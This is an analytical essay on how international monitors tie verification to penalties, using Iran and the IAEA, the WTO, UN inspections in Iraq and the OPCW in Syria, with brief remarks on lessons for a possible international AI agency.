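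Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss inspections while the American president kept threatening to attack its nuclear facilities, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. According to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), Iran's ambassador argued that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied in a joint statement to the Board on 19 November that no technical obstacle kept the inspectors out. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) quotes them accusing Iran of "stonewalling".

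Both sides have a point. The bombing explains the cancelled visit to Isfahan, but it doesn't explain why Iran has still not accounted for its uranium on paper, though fear of more bombing might. An account of where the uranium is would also show an attacker where to strike, and Iran complained to the IAEA about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. The agency promises to keep what it learns confidential, but a state under attack has to consider what would happen if the information leaked.

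The finding led directly to the referral of September 2026, since the Board's resolution cites it. It may also have prompted Iran to declare the Isfahan plant, because the declaration came on the day of the vote.

The Israeli attack followed the finding within a day, which is a reason to doubt that the finding caused it. Opinio Juris' *UN Sanctions on Iran* (2026) describes a large-scale operation against nuclear scientists and facilities, which would have taken more than a day to prepare. The finding may have made the attack easier to defend abroad. The war of 2026 is even less closely connected to the finding. Its opening strikes came eight months later and, according to the Associated Press account that Naharnet carried, targeted Revolutionary Guard command posts, air defences, missile sites and airfields.

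The snapback did not depend on the Board's finding either. The finding concerned Iran's safeguards agreement, while the E3 accused Iran of breaking the nuclear deal. The agency's monitoring did matter, because the E3 relied on IAEA reports showing that Iran had exceeded the deal's limits. The E3 also faced a mid-September deadline for a decision, whatever the Board had done in June.

The loss of access has more than one cause. France said that Iran had already restricted the agency's monitoring before the war, and that inspectors had lost track of large parts of the programme as a result. The complete exclusion from the damaged sites came after the strikes, and Iran's stated reasons for it concern the strikes. That is awkward for the view that a monitor keeps its access by staying out of enforcement. The IAEA neither ordered the bombing nor took part in it, and Iran held the agency's silence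 against it anyway. In November 2026 Iran was still accusing the IAEA of one-sided reports, this time because the agency had acknowledged that the attacks disrupted its work without calling them the main cause. (Miles Brundage, who writes on AI policy, takes from the Iranian case that an "IAEA for AI" would not be enough by itself, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*.)

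### Two other ways around a veto

The snapback lets a single government trigger the penalty. Other designs leave that decision to a vote of the monitor's member states, as in a proposal by Pierre Goldschmidt, the former head of IAEA safeguards. Others leave it to a panel of judges, as in the dispute system of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the main global trade agreements.

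| Design | What triggers the penalty | Who can still obstruct it | Pressure on those who monitor or judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapback | One participant's notification, unless the Security Council votes within 30 days to keep sanctions lifted | States that refuse to recognize or apply the sanctions; any Council member that rejects the experts | IAEA reports supply evidence, but its Board need not make a finding |
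| Goldschmidt's standing resolution | A finding of non-compliance by the IAEA's Board | A permanent member, before the resolution passes; afterwards, half of the Board members who vote | Every finding carries a penalty, so governments fight over the finding |
| WTO dispute system | A ruling that the losing state does not carry out | The losing state, by appealing when the appeals body has too few judges; any member that blocks appointments | Governments that dislike the rulings can stop replacing the judges |

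### Goldschmidt's standing resolution

The Security Council threatened penalties over both Kosovo and Iraq without settling who would decide whether a state deserved them, according to *Inspections and Their Enforcement*. In *The Urgent Need to Strengthen the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (2006), Goldschmidt proposed settling this in advance. He called on the Council to adopt a binding resolution that named no particular country and automatically authorized three steps whenever the IAEA found a state in non-compliance.

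Goldschmidt (2008) added a model agreement, the Temporary Complementary Protocol, to expand inspectors' limited authority in such a state. Part of the automatic response would then be more monitoring. Starting there is sensible because a Board member who would hesitate to vote for an embargo might still vote for more inspections.

Permanent members would have to accept the standing resolution when it passed, but none of them could later veto its use in a particular case. Repealing it would also be hard, because any one of them could veto the new resolution required. Governments that wanted to protect a state would have to win a vote in the IAEA's Board, where no state has a veto.

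New Paradigms Forum's *The Promise and Problems of Security Council “Automaticity”* objects that this would hand the Security Council's job to the IAEA. Once a finding has automatic legal consequences, the IAEA's Board in effect decides which penalties all states must apply, although the UN Charter gives that power to the Council. The Council might not be wrong to delegate a limited response. But doing so would change the agency's position, because governments that now lobby the Council would lobby the Board.

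The Board's record suggests that they would often succeed. In February 1993 it left the word "non-compliance" out of a resolution on North Korea, despite strong evidence, because the word would have obliged it to report the case. Governments on the Board softened their resolutions on North Korea, and later on Iran, even when the only consequence was a report to the UN.

Under Goldschmidt's rule, the Board's 17–6 vote against Syria in 2011 would have triggered an immediate response despite objections from Russia and China. But if all 11 states that abstained had voted no because more was at stake, the vote would have tied at 17–17, leaving neither a penalty nor an official finding about the reactor.

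The secretariat would face this pressure too. A Director General who knew that one sentence might trigger binding measures would have even more reason to soften it than ElBaradei did.

### The World Trade Organization

Before 1995, a country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling, because adopting it required a consensus of all members, including the loser. WTO members now adopt a ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. If the loser does not comply, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods, and the members grant that request under the same rule.

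Like the snapback, this makes the penalty the default, and no single state can prevent it. The difference is that a government cannot retaliate just because it believes another has cheated. A panel of trade experts first hears both sides and decides whether a breach occurred. This makes a false accusation less dangerous and gives a country facing retaliation an independent ruling to contest.

The weak point was the appeals stage. The WTO's Appellate Body had seven seats and needed three judges to hear a case. Members filled the seats by consensus, so any one of them could block an appointment. The United States complained that the judges were exceeding their authority and creating obligations that governments had never accepted, and it blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, fewer than three judges remained. Since members cannot adopt a ruling while an appeal is pending, a losing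 state could now prevent adoption by appealing to a body unable to hear the case.

The United States could do this through the consensus rule for appointments, without having to defeat any ruling. Russia and China later did much the same with the panel of experts on Iran. In that case the UN sanctions stayed in force without a panel to monitor them, whereas at the WTO a losing state could prevent the penalty from becoming available.

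In 2020 the European Union, China and some other members agreed that arbitrators would hear their appeals against each other, since the Appellate Body no longer could. This restored final rulings for disputes between those members, but the United States did not join the arrangement.

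## Iraq, 1991 to 2003: inspectors who answered to the Security Council

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council joined monitoring and enforcement in Iraq more closely than the snapback did. It created its own inspectors and kept an oil embargo in place until they could show that Iraq had disarmed. The United States and Britain threatened to bomb Iraq if it obstructed the inspectors.

### The terms of the ceasefire

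Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out the following February. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and it had 15 days to declare what it held. The Council adopted the resolution on 3 April by 12 votes to one, with Cuba voting against and Ecuador and Yemen abstaining. Iraq accepted it three days later.

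A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would inspect Iraq's sites and oversee the destruction of the weapons, while the IAEA would handle the nuclear programme. UNSCOM could choose additional sites to inspect, so Iraq could not keep a building off limits by leaving it out of its declaration.

Iraq could not resume normal oil exports until the Council agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament. Any permanent member could veto that agreement, so in this case a veto would keep the embargo in place. UNSCOM could not lift the embargo itself, but the Council was unlikely to do so without a favourable report from its inspectors.

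The arrangement gave Iraq a strong reason to cooperate only if it believed cooperation would end the embargo. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that by early 1999 the United States and Britain insisted on full disarmament first, while the other permanent members, Russia, France and China, wanted to lift the sanctions and rely on monitoring to stop Iraq from rearming. If Iraq's leaders expected an American veto whatever they did, they had little to gain by disclosing more.

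UNSCOM also had to find inspectors quickly. In June 1991 the Council encouraged governments to help "in cash and in kind", and UNSCOM came to rely mainly on seconded staff, whom governments lent to it and continued to pay. Some 40 countries contributed, according to TIME's *Bugging Saddam* (1999), and Russia's contribution included a senior KGB officer. Governments employed most of the people who knew what a weapons programme looked like, and some of them worked in intelligence.

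### What the inspectors destroyed

Iraq cheated from the start. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), it declared 48 operational missiles and kept 85, and it declared none of its biological weapons. In March 1992 it admitted that it had kept some banned weapons but said it had secretly destroyed them the previous summer. That left inspectors trying to work out from fragments and incomplete records how much had existed.

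They still achieved a great deal. By March 1998, UNSCOM (1998) had supervised the destruction of:

- 48 long-range missiles
- 38,537 filled and empty chemical munitions
- 690 tonnes of chemical weapons agent and more than 3,000 tonnes of ingredients
- Al-Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons factory

A year later, a review panel led by Brazil's ambassador put the total higher, at over 88,000 chemical munitions, because it included weapons whose destruction UNSCOM had confirmed but not supervised (Amorim, 1999, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*). UNSCOM had also destroyed or otherwise accounted for 817 of the 819 banned missiles that Iraq had imported, and the IAEA had removed the last weapons-usable nuclear material in February 1994. The panel concluded that "the bulk" of the banned programmes was gone. Fourteen of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA,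 so they were partly judging their own work, but searches after the 2003 invasion supported their conclusion.

It is harder to say how much of this the threat of force achieved, but it clearly helped inspectors get into Iraq. Iraq banned weapons inspections in August 1998 and stopped routine monitoring in October. Inter Press Service (1998) reported that on 14 November Iraq promised to let the inspectors resume work without restrictions, to avert missile strikes that President Clinton had already ordered. Clinton called off the strikes, and UNSCOM resumed its work three days later.

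But the threat was much less effective at making Iraq tell the truth. A government that opens a building to avoid being bombed can still remove the documents first. For four years after the ceasefire, Iraq denied having a biological weapons programme, despite the embargo and the risk of attack.

### The report of December 1998

Richard Butler, the Australian who led UNSCOM, reported on 15 December 1998 on whether Iraq had kept its November promise. In his letter (Butler 1998, in *The Iraq Crisis*), he acknowledged that Iraq had cooperated with most of the routine monitoring inspections. But UNSCOM had asked for 12 sets of documents in the chemical and missile areas, and Iraq provided papers in response to only one request. It still refused to hand over an air force record showing how many chemical munitions it had used in the 1980s. Inspectors could not get satisfactory access to a headquarters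 of the ruling Ba'ath Party, and they found that Iraq had removed relevant materials from other sites before they arrived. Butler concluded that Iraq had not cooperated fully and that UNSCOM could not do its disarmament work.

The IAEA's report on the same month said that Iraq had given it the cooperation it needed, according to the United Nations' *Lettre datée du 15 décembre 1998* (1998). The two reports don't necessarily contradict each other, since the IAEA had few nuclear questions left to settle and UNSCOM had many about chemical and biological weapons. But a government that wanted a reason to act, or not to act, could cite whichever report suited it.

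The inspectors left Iraq on 16 December, and American and British forces began four days of bombing the same day. Resolution 687 had left any "further steps" to the Security Council, but the two governments did not wait for it to vote, arguing that earlier resolutions already authorized force. Butler had withdrawn his staff for their safety, as FAIR, an American media watchdog, points out in correcting the common claim that Iraq expelled them.

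The bombing was supposed to punish Iraq for obstructing inspections, but Iraq responded by refusing to let the inspectors back and said it would discuss their return only after the sanctions had ended. No UN weapons inspectors worked there under the Council's disarmament mandate for almost four years. The threat of force was also somewhat weaker, because Iraq had survived the strikes it had tried to avoid in November.

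### Intelligence officers on the inspection teams

Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying for the United States. In January and March 1999, American newspapers reported that the accusation was partly true.

The January reports concerned an eavesdropping operation that UNSCOM itself had started. In 1995 General Hussein Kamel, who had married into Saddam Hussein's family, fled to Jordan and revealed that the units hiding Iraq's weapons were the same ones that guarded Saddam. Inspectors decided to listen to those units' radio traffic. Scott Ritter, a senior inspector and former US Marine, obtained scanners from Israeli intelligence, and inspectors carried them around Iraq in backpacks. British analysts who reviewed the recordings found 99% of them useless, according to TIME.

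The United States took over the operation in March 1998. Its agents entered Baghdad as members of UNSCOM and hid automatic listening devices that transmitted to the US National Security Agency. Ritter told the Boston Globe, in an article archived by Global Policy Forum, that the UN had controlled the operation until then and that his team threw away anything it learned about Saddam's personal safety. After the takeover, the United States passed on what it considered relevant to UNSCOM's work and kept the rest.

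American officials replied that they had been helping UNSCOM at its request. That was true, but the same recorded conversation might reveal both where Iraq had hidden documents, which would help inspectors, and where Saddam's guards were, which would help bomber pilots. The newspapers reported that the information had helped the United States choose targets in December. Officials conceded to TIME that the recordings could provide details of possible targets, though they said the help was only moderate.

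The March report, about a video system UNSCOM had installed in 1996, was worse. The system sent pictures from cameras at Iraqi sites to UNSCOM's Baghdad office. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* says the Washington Post found that American technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment, without UNSCOM's knowledge, to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders. The messages had nothing to do with UNSCOM's search for banned weapons. Butler, his predecessor Rolf Ekeus and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan denied knowing about the operation. The White House would not confirm the details, but its spokesman told CBS News that everything the United States had done was to support UNSCOM.

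An exasperated White House aide told TIME that "the whole purpose of UNSCOM was to spy on Iraq". The aide was partly right, because any inspector's job is to discover what a government would rather hide. But Iraq had agreed to reveal its weapons to the UN, not its army's communications to a country that was bombing it.

Some of this could have happened to a monitor with no connection to sanctions or force. The antennas got into UNSCOM's equipment because the commission depended on borrowed technicians. A purely scientific mission with the same technicians would have been just as vulnerable. The link to enforcement made the consequences more serious, since the state collecting the information could use it in an attack.

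### What UNMOVIC changed

In December 1999, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Eleven members voted for resolution 1284, which created UNMOVIC, and Russia, France, China and Malaysia abstained. Hans Blix, the former head of the IAEA, became its executive chairman.

UNMOVIC still answered to the Council, but Blix's organizational plan, published by the United Nations (2000), changed who employed the inspectors. Most would be UN employees, paid by the UN and forbidden to take instructions from any government. Blix could accept experts paid by governments only in special circumstances. About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left, and the remaining staff had to compete for the new jobs.

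The plan also said the flow of intelligence "must be one-way only". Governments could tell UNMOVIC where to look, through Blix or a single office, but they could not expect its findings in return. Inspectors could still ask a government to clarify its information and tell it what else would be useful. Amorim's panel had recommended similar rules and added that inspectors should stick to facts in public and leave political judgements to the Council.

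These rules had limits. UNMOVIC later used American U-2 and French Mirage aircraft to photograph Iraq, and a rule about what inspectors may share cannot stop a government from keeping pictures that its own aircraft took. Inspectors' questions can also reveal some of what they already know.

An AI agency could have similar trouble finding staff. Many of the people who could tell from a data centre's records what its chips had computed work for leading AI companies, most of which are American or Chinese. If those companies lent engineers to the agency, a rival would have good reason to fear for its trade secrets. Employing the engineers directly would help, although some would presumably want to return to industry when their contracts ended.

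Resolution 1284 made the staff more independent of governments but tied their reports more closely to sanctions. In the full text, in the Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284*, the Council said it intended to suspend most civilian trade restrictions if UNMOVIC and the IAEA reported that Iraq had cooperated "in all respects" for 120 days. If the head of either body later reported that Iraq had stopped cooperating, the restrictions would return on the fifth working day unless the Council decided otherwise.

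This rule needed only a negative report from Blix or ElBaradei, whereas the later snapback on Iran needed an accusation from a government. The Council never tested the rule, because Iraq kept UNMOVIC out until late 2002 and the suspension never began. If it had, both men would have faced the same pressure to soften their reports as a Director General would under Goldschmidt's standing resolution.

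### What Blix and ElBaradei told the Council

Inspectors returned on 27 November 2002, as the United States was preparing to invade. In resolution 1441, the Council had just given Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply. By mid-February UNMOVIC had carried out more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites, all without notice and almost always with prompt access. In *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (2003), Blix told the Council that his inspectors had faced far fewer difficulties than UNSCOM had, and that this "may well be due to the strong outside pressure".

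That pressure also produced some disarmament. Iraq had declared its Al Samoud 2 missile, and experts from several countries calculated that it could fly farther than the 150-kilometre limit. Iraq disagreed but began destroying the missiles under UNMOVIC's supervision, with 34 destroyed by 7 March. Some Council members argued that Iraq was acting only because it faced an imminent attack. If so, the threat worked, but Iraq's cooperation might fade once the troops went home.

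The inspectors did not find the weapons that American and British officials described. In *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, Blix reported only a small number of empty chemical munitions. He added that Iraqi records left about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent unaccounted for. He warned the Council not to "jump to the conclusion" that this agent existed, but did not rule it out. Three weeks later he reported no evidence of mobile biological laboratories or of underground factories in the places his teams had checked.

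Governments gave UNMOVIC intelligence about where to look. One tip led to a private home containing documents about enriching uranium with lasers, while others led to sites with nothing banned in them. Blix said in March that he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors.

Blix also questioned American evidence in front of the Council. Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, had presented two satellite pictures as evidence that Iraq had cleared a munitions depot before an inspection. Blix pointed out that the pictures were taken several weeks apart and that the movement could just as easily have been routine. He did this even though UNMOVIC answered to a Council on which the United States held a veto. The staffing reforms may have helped, but Blix's character probably mattered too, and there is no way to tell how another chairman would have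 behaved.

ElBaradei was more definite about nuclear weapons. On 27 January he said that the IAEA had found no evidence of a revived programme and could provide credible assurance within a few months if Iraq cooperated, according to UN News' *IAEA chief* (2003). On 7 March he rejected the claim, central to the American case, that Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for centrifuges. The IAEA had found no evidence that Iraq intended them for anything but rockets.

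Blix said UNMOVIC would need "not years, nor weeks, but months" to resolve the main remaining disarmament questions. But the United States and Britain advised the UN to consider the safety of its staff, Annan ordered the inspectors out, and they left on 18 March. The invasion began the next day without a new Council vote authorizing it. Blix recalled in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* (2003) that he presented the Council with a plan for further inspections on the day of the invasion, and that the Council took no decision.

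The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country for well over a year. Its head, Charles Duelfer, who had been Butler's deputy at UNSCOM, concluded that Iraq had given up its banned weapons in 1991 and had no stockpiles when the invasion began, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Report Concludes Iraq Had No WMD When Invaded* (2004). The group also found no mobile biological factories and no attempt to restart the nuclear programme. American intelligence had been right about the long-range missiles, but UNMOVIC had already found them and begun destroying them.

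So ElBaradei's conclusion was correct, and Blix had been right not to treat missing records as hidden weapons. Iraq had apparently told the truth about destroying most of its stockpile in 1991, but because it did so secretly, the claim was almost impossible to prove. Amorim's panel had warned in 1999 that complete verification might be unattainable and that how much uncertainty to accept was a policy judgement, which the United States and Britain made for themselves in 2003.

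The inspectors' reports may have made it easier for other governments to oppose the war, but they could not prevent it. Giving UNMOVIC more power over sanctions would not have changed this, since the two governments that invaded were not under inspection. PBS (2004) reported that Duelfer later said American analysts had lacked "ground truth" about Iraq because the United States had so few sources there, but by March 2003 UNMOVIC and the IAEA had spent more than three months collecting it.

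## Chemical weapons in Syria: establishing the facts and naming the culprit

Inspectors in Iraq had to find out whether banned weapons still existed, but in Syria such weapons were being used, and the argument soon became about who was using them. The Security Council created a body in 2015 to name the party responsible, a task called attribution. Russia ended that body in 2017, and the members of the OPCW then voted to have their own organisation do the job.

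### What OPCW inspectors may do

Outside laboratories analyse the samples that OPCW inspectors take, and these laboratories must keep passing the OPCW's proficiency tests, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). But routine visits to declared sites are of little use against a government that leaves a site out of its declaration.

The challenge inspection exists for that case, because it can cover any place in another member's territory. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the OPCW's Director-General has to give the accused state only 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. The Executive Council also has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes 31 votes, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused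 may vote.

The accused state can still shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and the Convention's Verification Annex gives it up to 108 hours after the team arrives to allow access inside the site. The inspectors then report to every member on what they found and how well the state cooperated. When the Executive Council reviews the report, it also considers whether the accuser abused the right to request an inspection, in which case the accuser may have to pay for it.

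For years, several states accused Syria of hiding weapons, yet none of them had used this power by 2019. One likely reason is that a team that found nothing would seem to clear Syria.

Before the Conference of all members can suspend a state's rights, the Executive Council must ask the state to fix the problem by a deadline. If a case is both grave and urgent, the Council can take it to the UN without waiting for the Conference.

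### Disarmament and the first investigators

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes. Under pressure from Washington and Moscow, Syria agreed to join the OPCW and hand over its stockpile to avert the strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). The Security Council backed the agreement in resolution 2118 and warned of measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter if Syria did not comply.

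Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships carried them abroad in 2014, and other countries have since destroyed them all. The OPCW also verified the destruction of the 27 production facilities on Syria's list. This was a lot to achieve during a civil war, and it happened in large part because of the threat of force. But the destruction covered only what Syria had admitted to. The OPCW's Secretariat later raised 26 issues with the declaration and had settled only seven by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

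Attacks with chlorine began in 2014. Chlorine has many legal uses, such as purifying water, but the Convention bans its use as a weapon. That April the Director-General set up the Fact-Finding Mission, which interviewed witnesses and studied samples to establish whether someone had used a toxic chemical. Its terms of reference, agreed with Syria, did not allow it to identify who had used the chemical.

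The Mission soon reported that someone had used chlorine repeatedly in several northern villages. Witnesses had heard helicopters just before the attacks, and only the government's side flew helicopters in that war. Readers could easily infer that the government's side was responsible, but the OPCW had not said so, and Syria and Russia could therefore go on blaming the rebels.

### The Joint Investigative Mechanism

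In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, voted unanimously to fill this gap. It created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism for one year to identify those responsible "to the greatest extent feasible", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution 2235 (2015)* (2015).

In 2016 the Mechanism blamed Syria's armed forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015. It also blamed the Islamic State group for an attack on the town of Marea, so it was not simply building a case against the government. The Council renewed the Mechanism's mandate for another year in November 2016. But in February 2017 Western governments proposed sanctions based on the Mechanism's findings, and Russia and China vetoed them.

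On 4 April 2017 a sarin attack killed scores of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The Mechanism was due to report on it on 26 October. On 24 October Russia vetoed another renewal of the Mechanism's mandate, saying the Council should see the report first. The report held Syria responsible. Russia vetoed a second attempt at renewal on 16 November, the tenth time it had blocked Council action on Syria, according to UN News' *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons*. The next day it vetoed a Japanese proposal for a 30-day extension, and the Mechanism closed.

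Russia's complaints about the investigation had some substance. The investigators never visited Khan Shaykhun, which they considered too dangerous, and they took no samples at the air base from which the aircraft had supposedly flown. They relied on other evidence, including chemical traces linking the sarin to Syria's original stockpile. Russia demanded major changes to the Mechanism's methods, as the Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* recounts. It proposed renewing the Mechanism on those terms, but its draft won only four votes, with seven against, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. The Mechanism's closure meant the same team could not answer Russia's objections.

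### The vote of June 2018

On 7 April 2018, dozens of people died in another apparent chemical attack, in the Damascus suburb of Douma. Three days later Russia vetoed an American proposal for a new investigative body. Britain and ten other states then called a special session of the OPCW's Conference, where each state has one vote and Russia has no veto.

Britain had its own reason to act, because it blamed Russia for poisoning a former Russian spy with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury that March. It drafted the decision that the Conference adopted on 27 June, the OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018). The decision requires the Secretariat to identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria where the Fact-Finding Mission has found that chemical use was likely and the Joint Investigative Mechanism did not report. It also lets the Director-General help any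 other member that is investigating an attack on its own territory to identify the culprits, if that member asks.

McLeish's *Chemical weapons* records the main objections. Russia argued that only the Security Council may coerce states and that attribution is part of that power. Iran argued that the Convention gives the Secretariat no right to assign blame, and other opponents said that members would have to amend it first. Russia's argument conflates attribution with coercion, since a report that names an air force does not by itself penalize the state. Iran's argument is better, because the Convention doesn't mention attribution by name and a government that joined in 1997 might not have expected it. But the Verification Annex requires investigators of an alleged attack to report anything they learn that might identify the origin of the weapons, and the 2018 decision borrows this language.

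An AI agreement could avoid this argument by stating whether the agency's staff may name the responsible party. The question would come up early, because a data centre in one country can run a job for a company based in another. Electricity records might show that a forbidden training run took place without showing who ordered it.

The table gives the main votes on naming or penalizing those responsible.

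| Date | Body | Proposal | For, against, abstaining | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | Security Council | Create the Joint Investigative Mechanism | 15, 0, 0 | Adopted |
| February 2017 | Security Council | Sanctions over chemical attacks | 9, 3, 3 | Vetoed by Russia and China |
| 24 October 2017 | Security Council | Renew the Mechanism for a year | 11, 2, 2 | Vetoed by Russia |
| 16 November 2017 | Security Council | Renew the Mechanism for a year | 11, 2, 2 | Vetoed by Russia |
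| 17 November 2017 | Security Council | Extend the Mechanism by 30 days | 12, 2, 1 | Vetoed by Russia |
| April 2018 | Security Council | Create a new investigative body | 12, 2, 1 | Vetoed by Russia |
| June 2018 | OPCW Conference | Give attribution to the Secretariat | 82, 24, 26 | Adopted |
| July 2020 | OPCW Executive Council | Give Syria 90 days to correct its breaches | 29, 3, 9 | Adopted |
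| April 2021 | OPCW Conference | Suspend some of Syria's rights | 87, 15, 34 | Adopted |

Both proposals passed the Conference only because abstentions do not count. A proposal needs the support of two thirds of the members who vote for or against it. On that basis, the 2018 decision had 77% support and the 2021 suspension had 85%. If abstentions had counted, support would have been 62% and 64%, both below two thirds.

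The opponents did better in the Executive Council, where abstaining has the same effect as voting no. In October 2018 they objected to the funding for attribution in the OPCW's budget, and the budget got 27 votes, one short of what it needed. The full Conference passed it the following month by 99 votes to 27. Freeing attribution from the veto therefore required winning votes on both the mandate and the budget.

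The OPCW was also under attack from outside. On 13 April 2018, Dutch intelligence caught Russian military intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, preparing to hack into its networks. The OPCW did not yet have the power to name culprits on its own. Governments may have reason to spy on a monitor that can't punish anyone if its findings could embarrass them.

### From the first report to the suspension

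The Secretariat set up the Investigation and Identification Team to do the new work. The team decides whether there are reasonable grounds to believe that a particular party was responsible, which is a lower standard than a criminal trial uses. It is not a court, and it cannot declare a state in breach of the Convention. That decision remains with the members.

Its first report, in April 2020, concerned three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Although Syria had refused to cooperate, the team concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin in two of the attacks and chlorine in the third, which targeted a hospital.

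The Executive Council responded that July. It reasoned that if Syria had used sarin in 2017, it could not have declared and destroyed all its chemical weapons in 2014. It gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks and all its remaining chemical weapons, and to resolve the outstanding issues with its original declaration. Syria did none of these things.

In April 2021 the Conference adopted a French motion to suspend some of Syria's rights, the Oman Observer reported. Syria lost the right to vote in the Conference and the Executive Council, to stand for election to the Council, and to hold office in either body (Abdulghany, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*). It remained a member with the same duties as before and could still attend meetings. The OPCW had never before imposed this penalty on any state, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons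 watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

The penalty came four years after the attacks, and L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls it largely symbolic. Assad's government made no visible concession to get its vote back. A government willing to gas a hospital seems unlikely to make concessions for the right to stand for election in The Hague.

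### Penalties from individual states

Governments acting without the Security Council imposed harsher penalties. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base three days after the attack on Khan Shaykhun. After the Douma attack, the United States, Britain and France bombed sites that they linked to the chemical weapons programme. In both cases, they acted before an international body had named a culprit for the attack. The first strike came more than six months before the Joint Investigative Mechanism's report, and the second was on 14 April 2018, the day the Fact-Finding Mission's team began arriving in Damascus.

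Governments that move that fast rely on their own intelligence, so a slow monitor has little influence over whether they use force. Such a monitor can matter more for penalties that take years. In 2017 the United States imposed sanctions on 271 employees of the Syrian research centre behind the programme. In 2018 the European Union created a sanctions list for chemical weapons, which it has used against people from Syria and Russia.

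Prosecutors can also use the evidence. The 2018 decision requires the OPCW to preserve what it collects and share it with a UN body that prepares cases on crimes in Syria. In November 2023 French judges issued an arrest warrant for Bashar al-Assad over the sarin attacks of August 2013. France's highest court cancelled it in July 2025 because Assad had immunity as a serving head of state when the judges issued it. He had lost that immunity by the time of the ruling, and the judges issued a new warrant.

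The attack on Douma is the last that the OPCW has attributed to Assad's forces. The government recaptured Douma that same week and most other rebel-held areas near Damascus soon afterwards, so it had fewer places left to attack. That makes it hard to tell how much the air strikes that followed the attack, or the creation of a team that would name those responsible, deterred further attacks.

### The dispute over Douma

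Douma is also the case in which the OPCW's own inspectors disagreed. In its final report of March 2019, the Fact-Finding Mission found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon there. Its team had examined two gas cylinders. One lay on a roof terrace over a hole in the concrete, above the rooms where many of the victims had died. The other lay on a bed in a different building.

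Two months later, an internal assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer who had inspected the cylinders in Douma, leaked. He had compared the damage to the cylinders with the damage to the buildings and concluded that both had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. If he was right, the rebels might have staged the scene to provoke Western air strikes.

A second inspector, a chemist who had worked on the investigation's interim report, objected to how managers had edited it in June 2018. He argued that they had overstated the evidence for chlorine. The samples contained only traces of chlorinated compounds, which could have come from household bleach. Toxicologists the team consulted that month also doubted that chlorine explained how quickly the victims had collapsed and foamed at the mouth, and the final report did not mention their doubts.

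Fernando Arias, the Director-General, stood by the report. In February 2020 he published the results of an inquiry into the leaks. The inquiry found that Henderson had played only a minor supporting role and that the chemist had left the OPCW in August 2018, before most of the analysis. Arias said that neither man had seen all the evidence and that outside engineers had reached different conclusions from Henderson's.

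This was only a partial answer, because the inquiry examined how confidential documents had leaked and did not test whether the two inspectors' technical arguments were right. José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General, was among those who called on it to give the inspectors a proper hearing.

Arias also said he left out Henderson's assessment because it bore on attribution, which lay outside the Fact-Finding Mission's mandate. He told Henderson to submit it to the new Investigation and Identification Team. This followed the rules, but in Douma it was hard to separate what had happened from who was responsible. The Mission's report described how a falling cylinder could have made the hole in the roof, and only one side in the war had aircraft to drop it from.

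The Investigation and Identification Team reported in January 2023 that there were reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders and that the gas from one of them killed 43 people, whom the team identified by name. The team drew on 66 witness statements, 70 samples, satellite images and computer simulations of how the cylinders fell and how the gas spread. According to the team, one cylinder ruptured and filled the building with chlorine at a very high concentration, which would help to explain the rapid deaths. The team also investigated the theory that someone had staged the attack and found no concrete evidence for it.

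Russia and Syria rejected the findings, as did the OPCW's critics, who pointed out that the organisation was in effect reviewing itself. The 2023 report is still the more persuasive account, because it explains the cylinders, the deaths and the helicopter flights together, while the staging theory doesn't explain how 43 people died. In January 2025, medical workers from Douma told the news agency AFP that Assad's officials had pressured them into denying the attack, which further supports the report. Those officials had lost power by then, so the workers had less to fear from them, but they also had some reason to please the new government.

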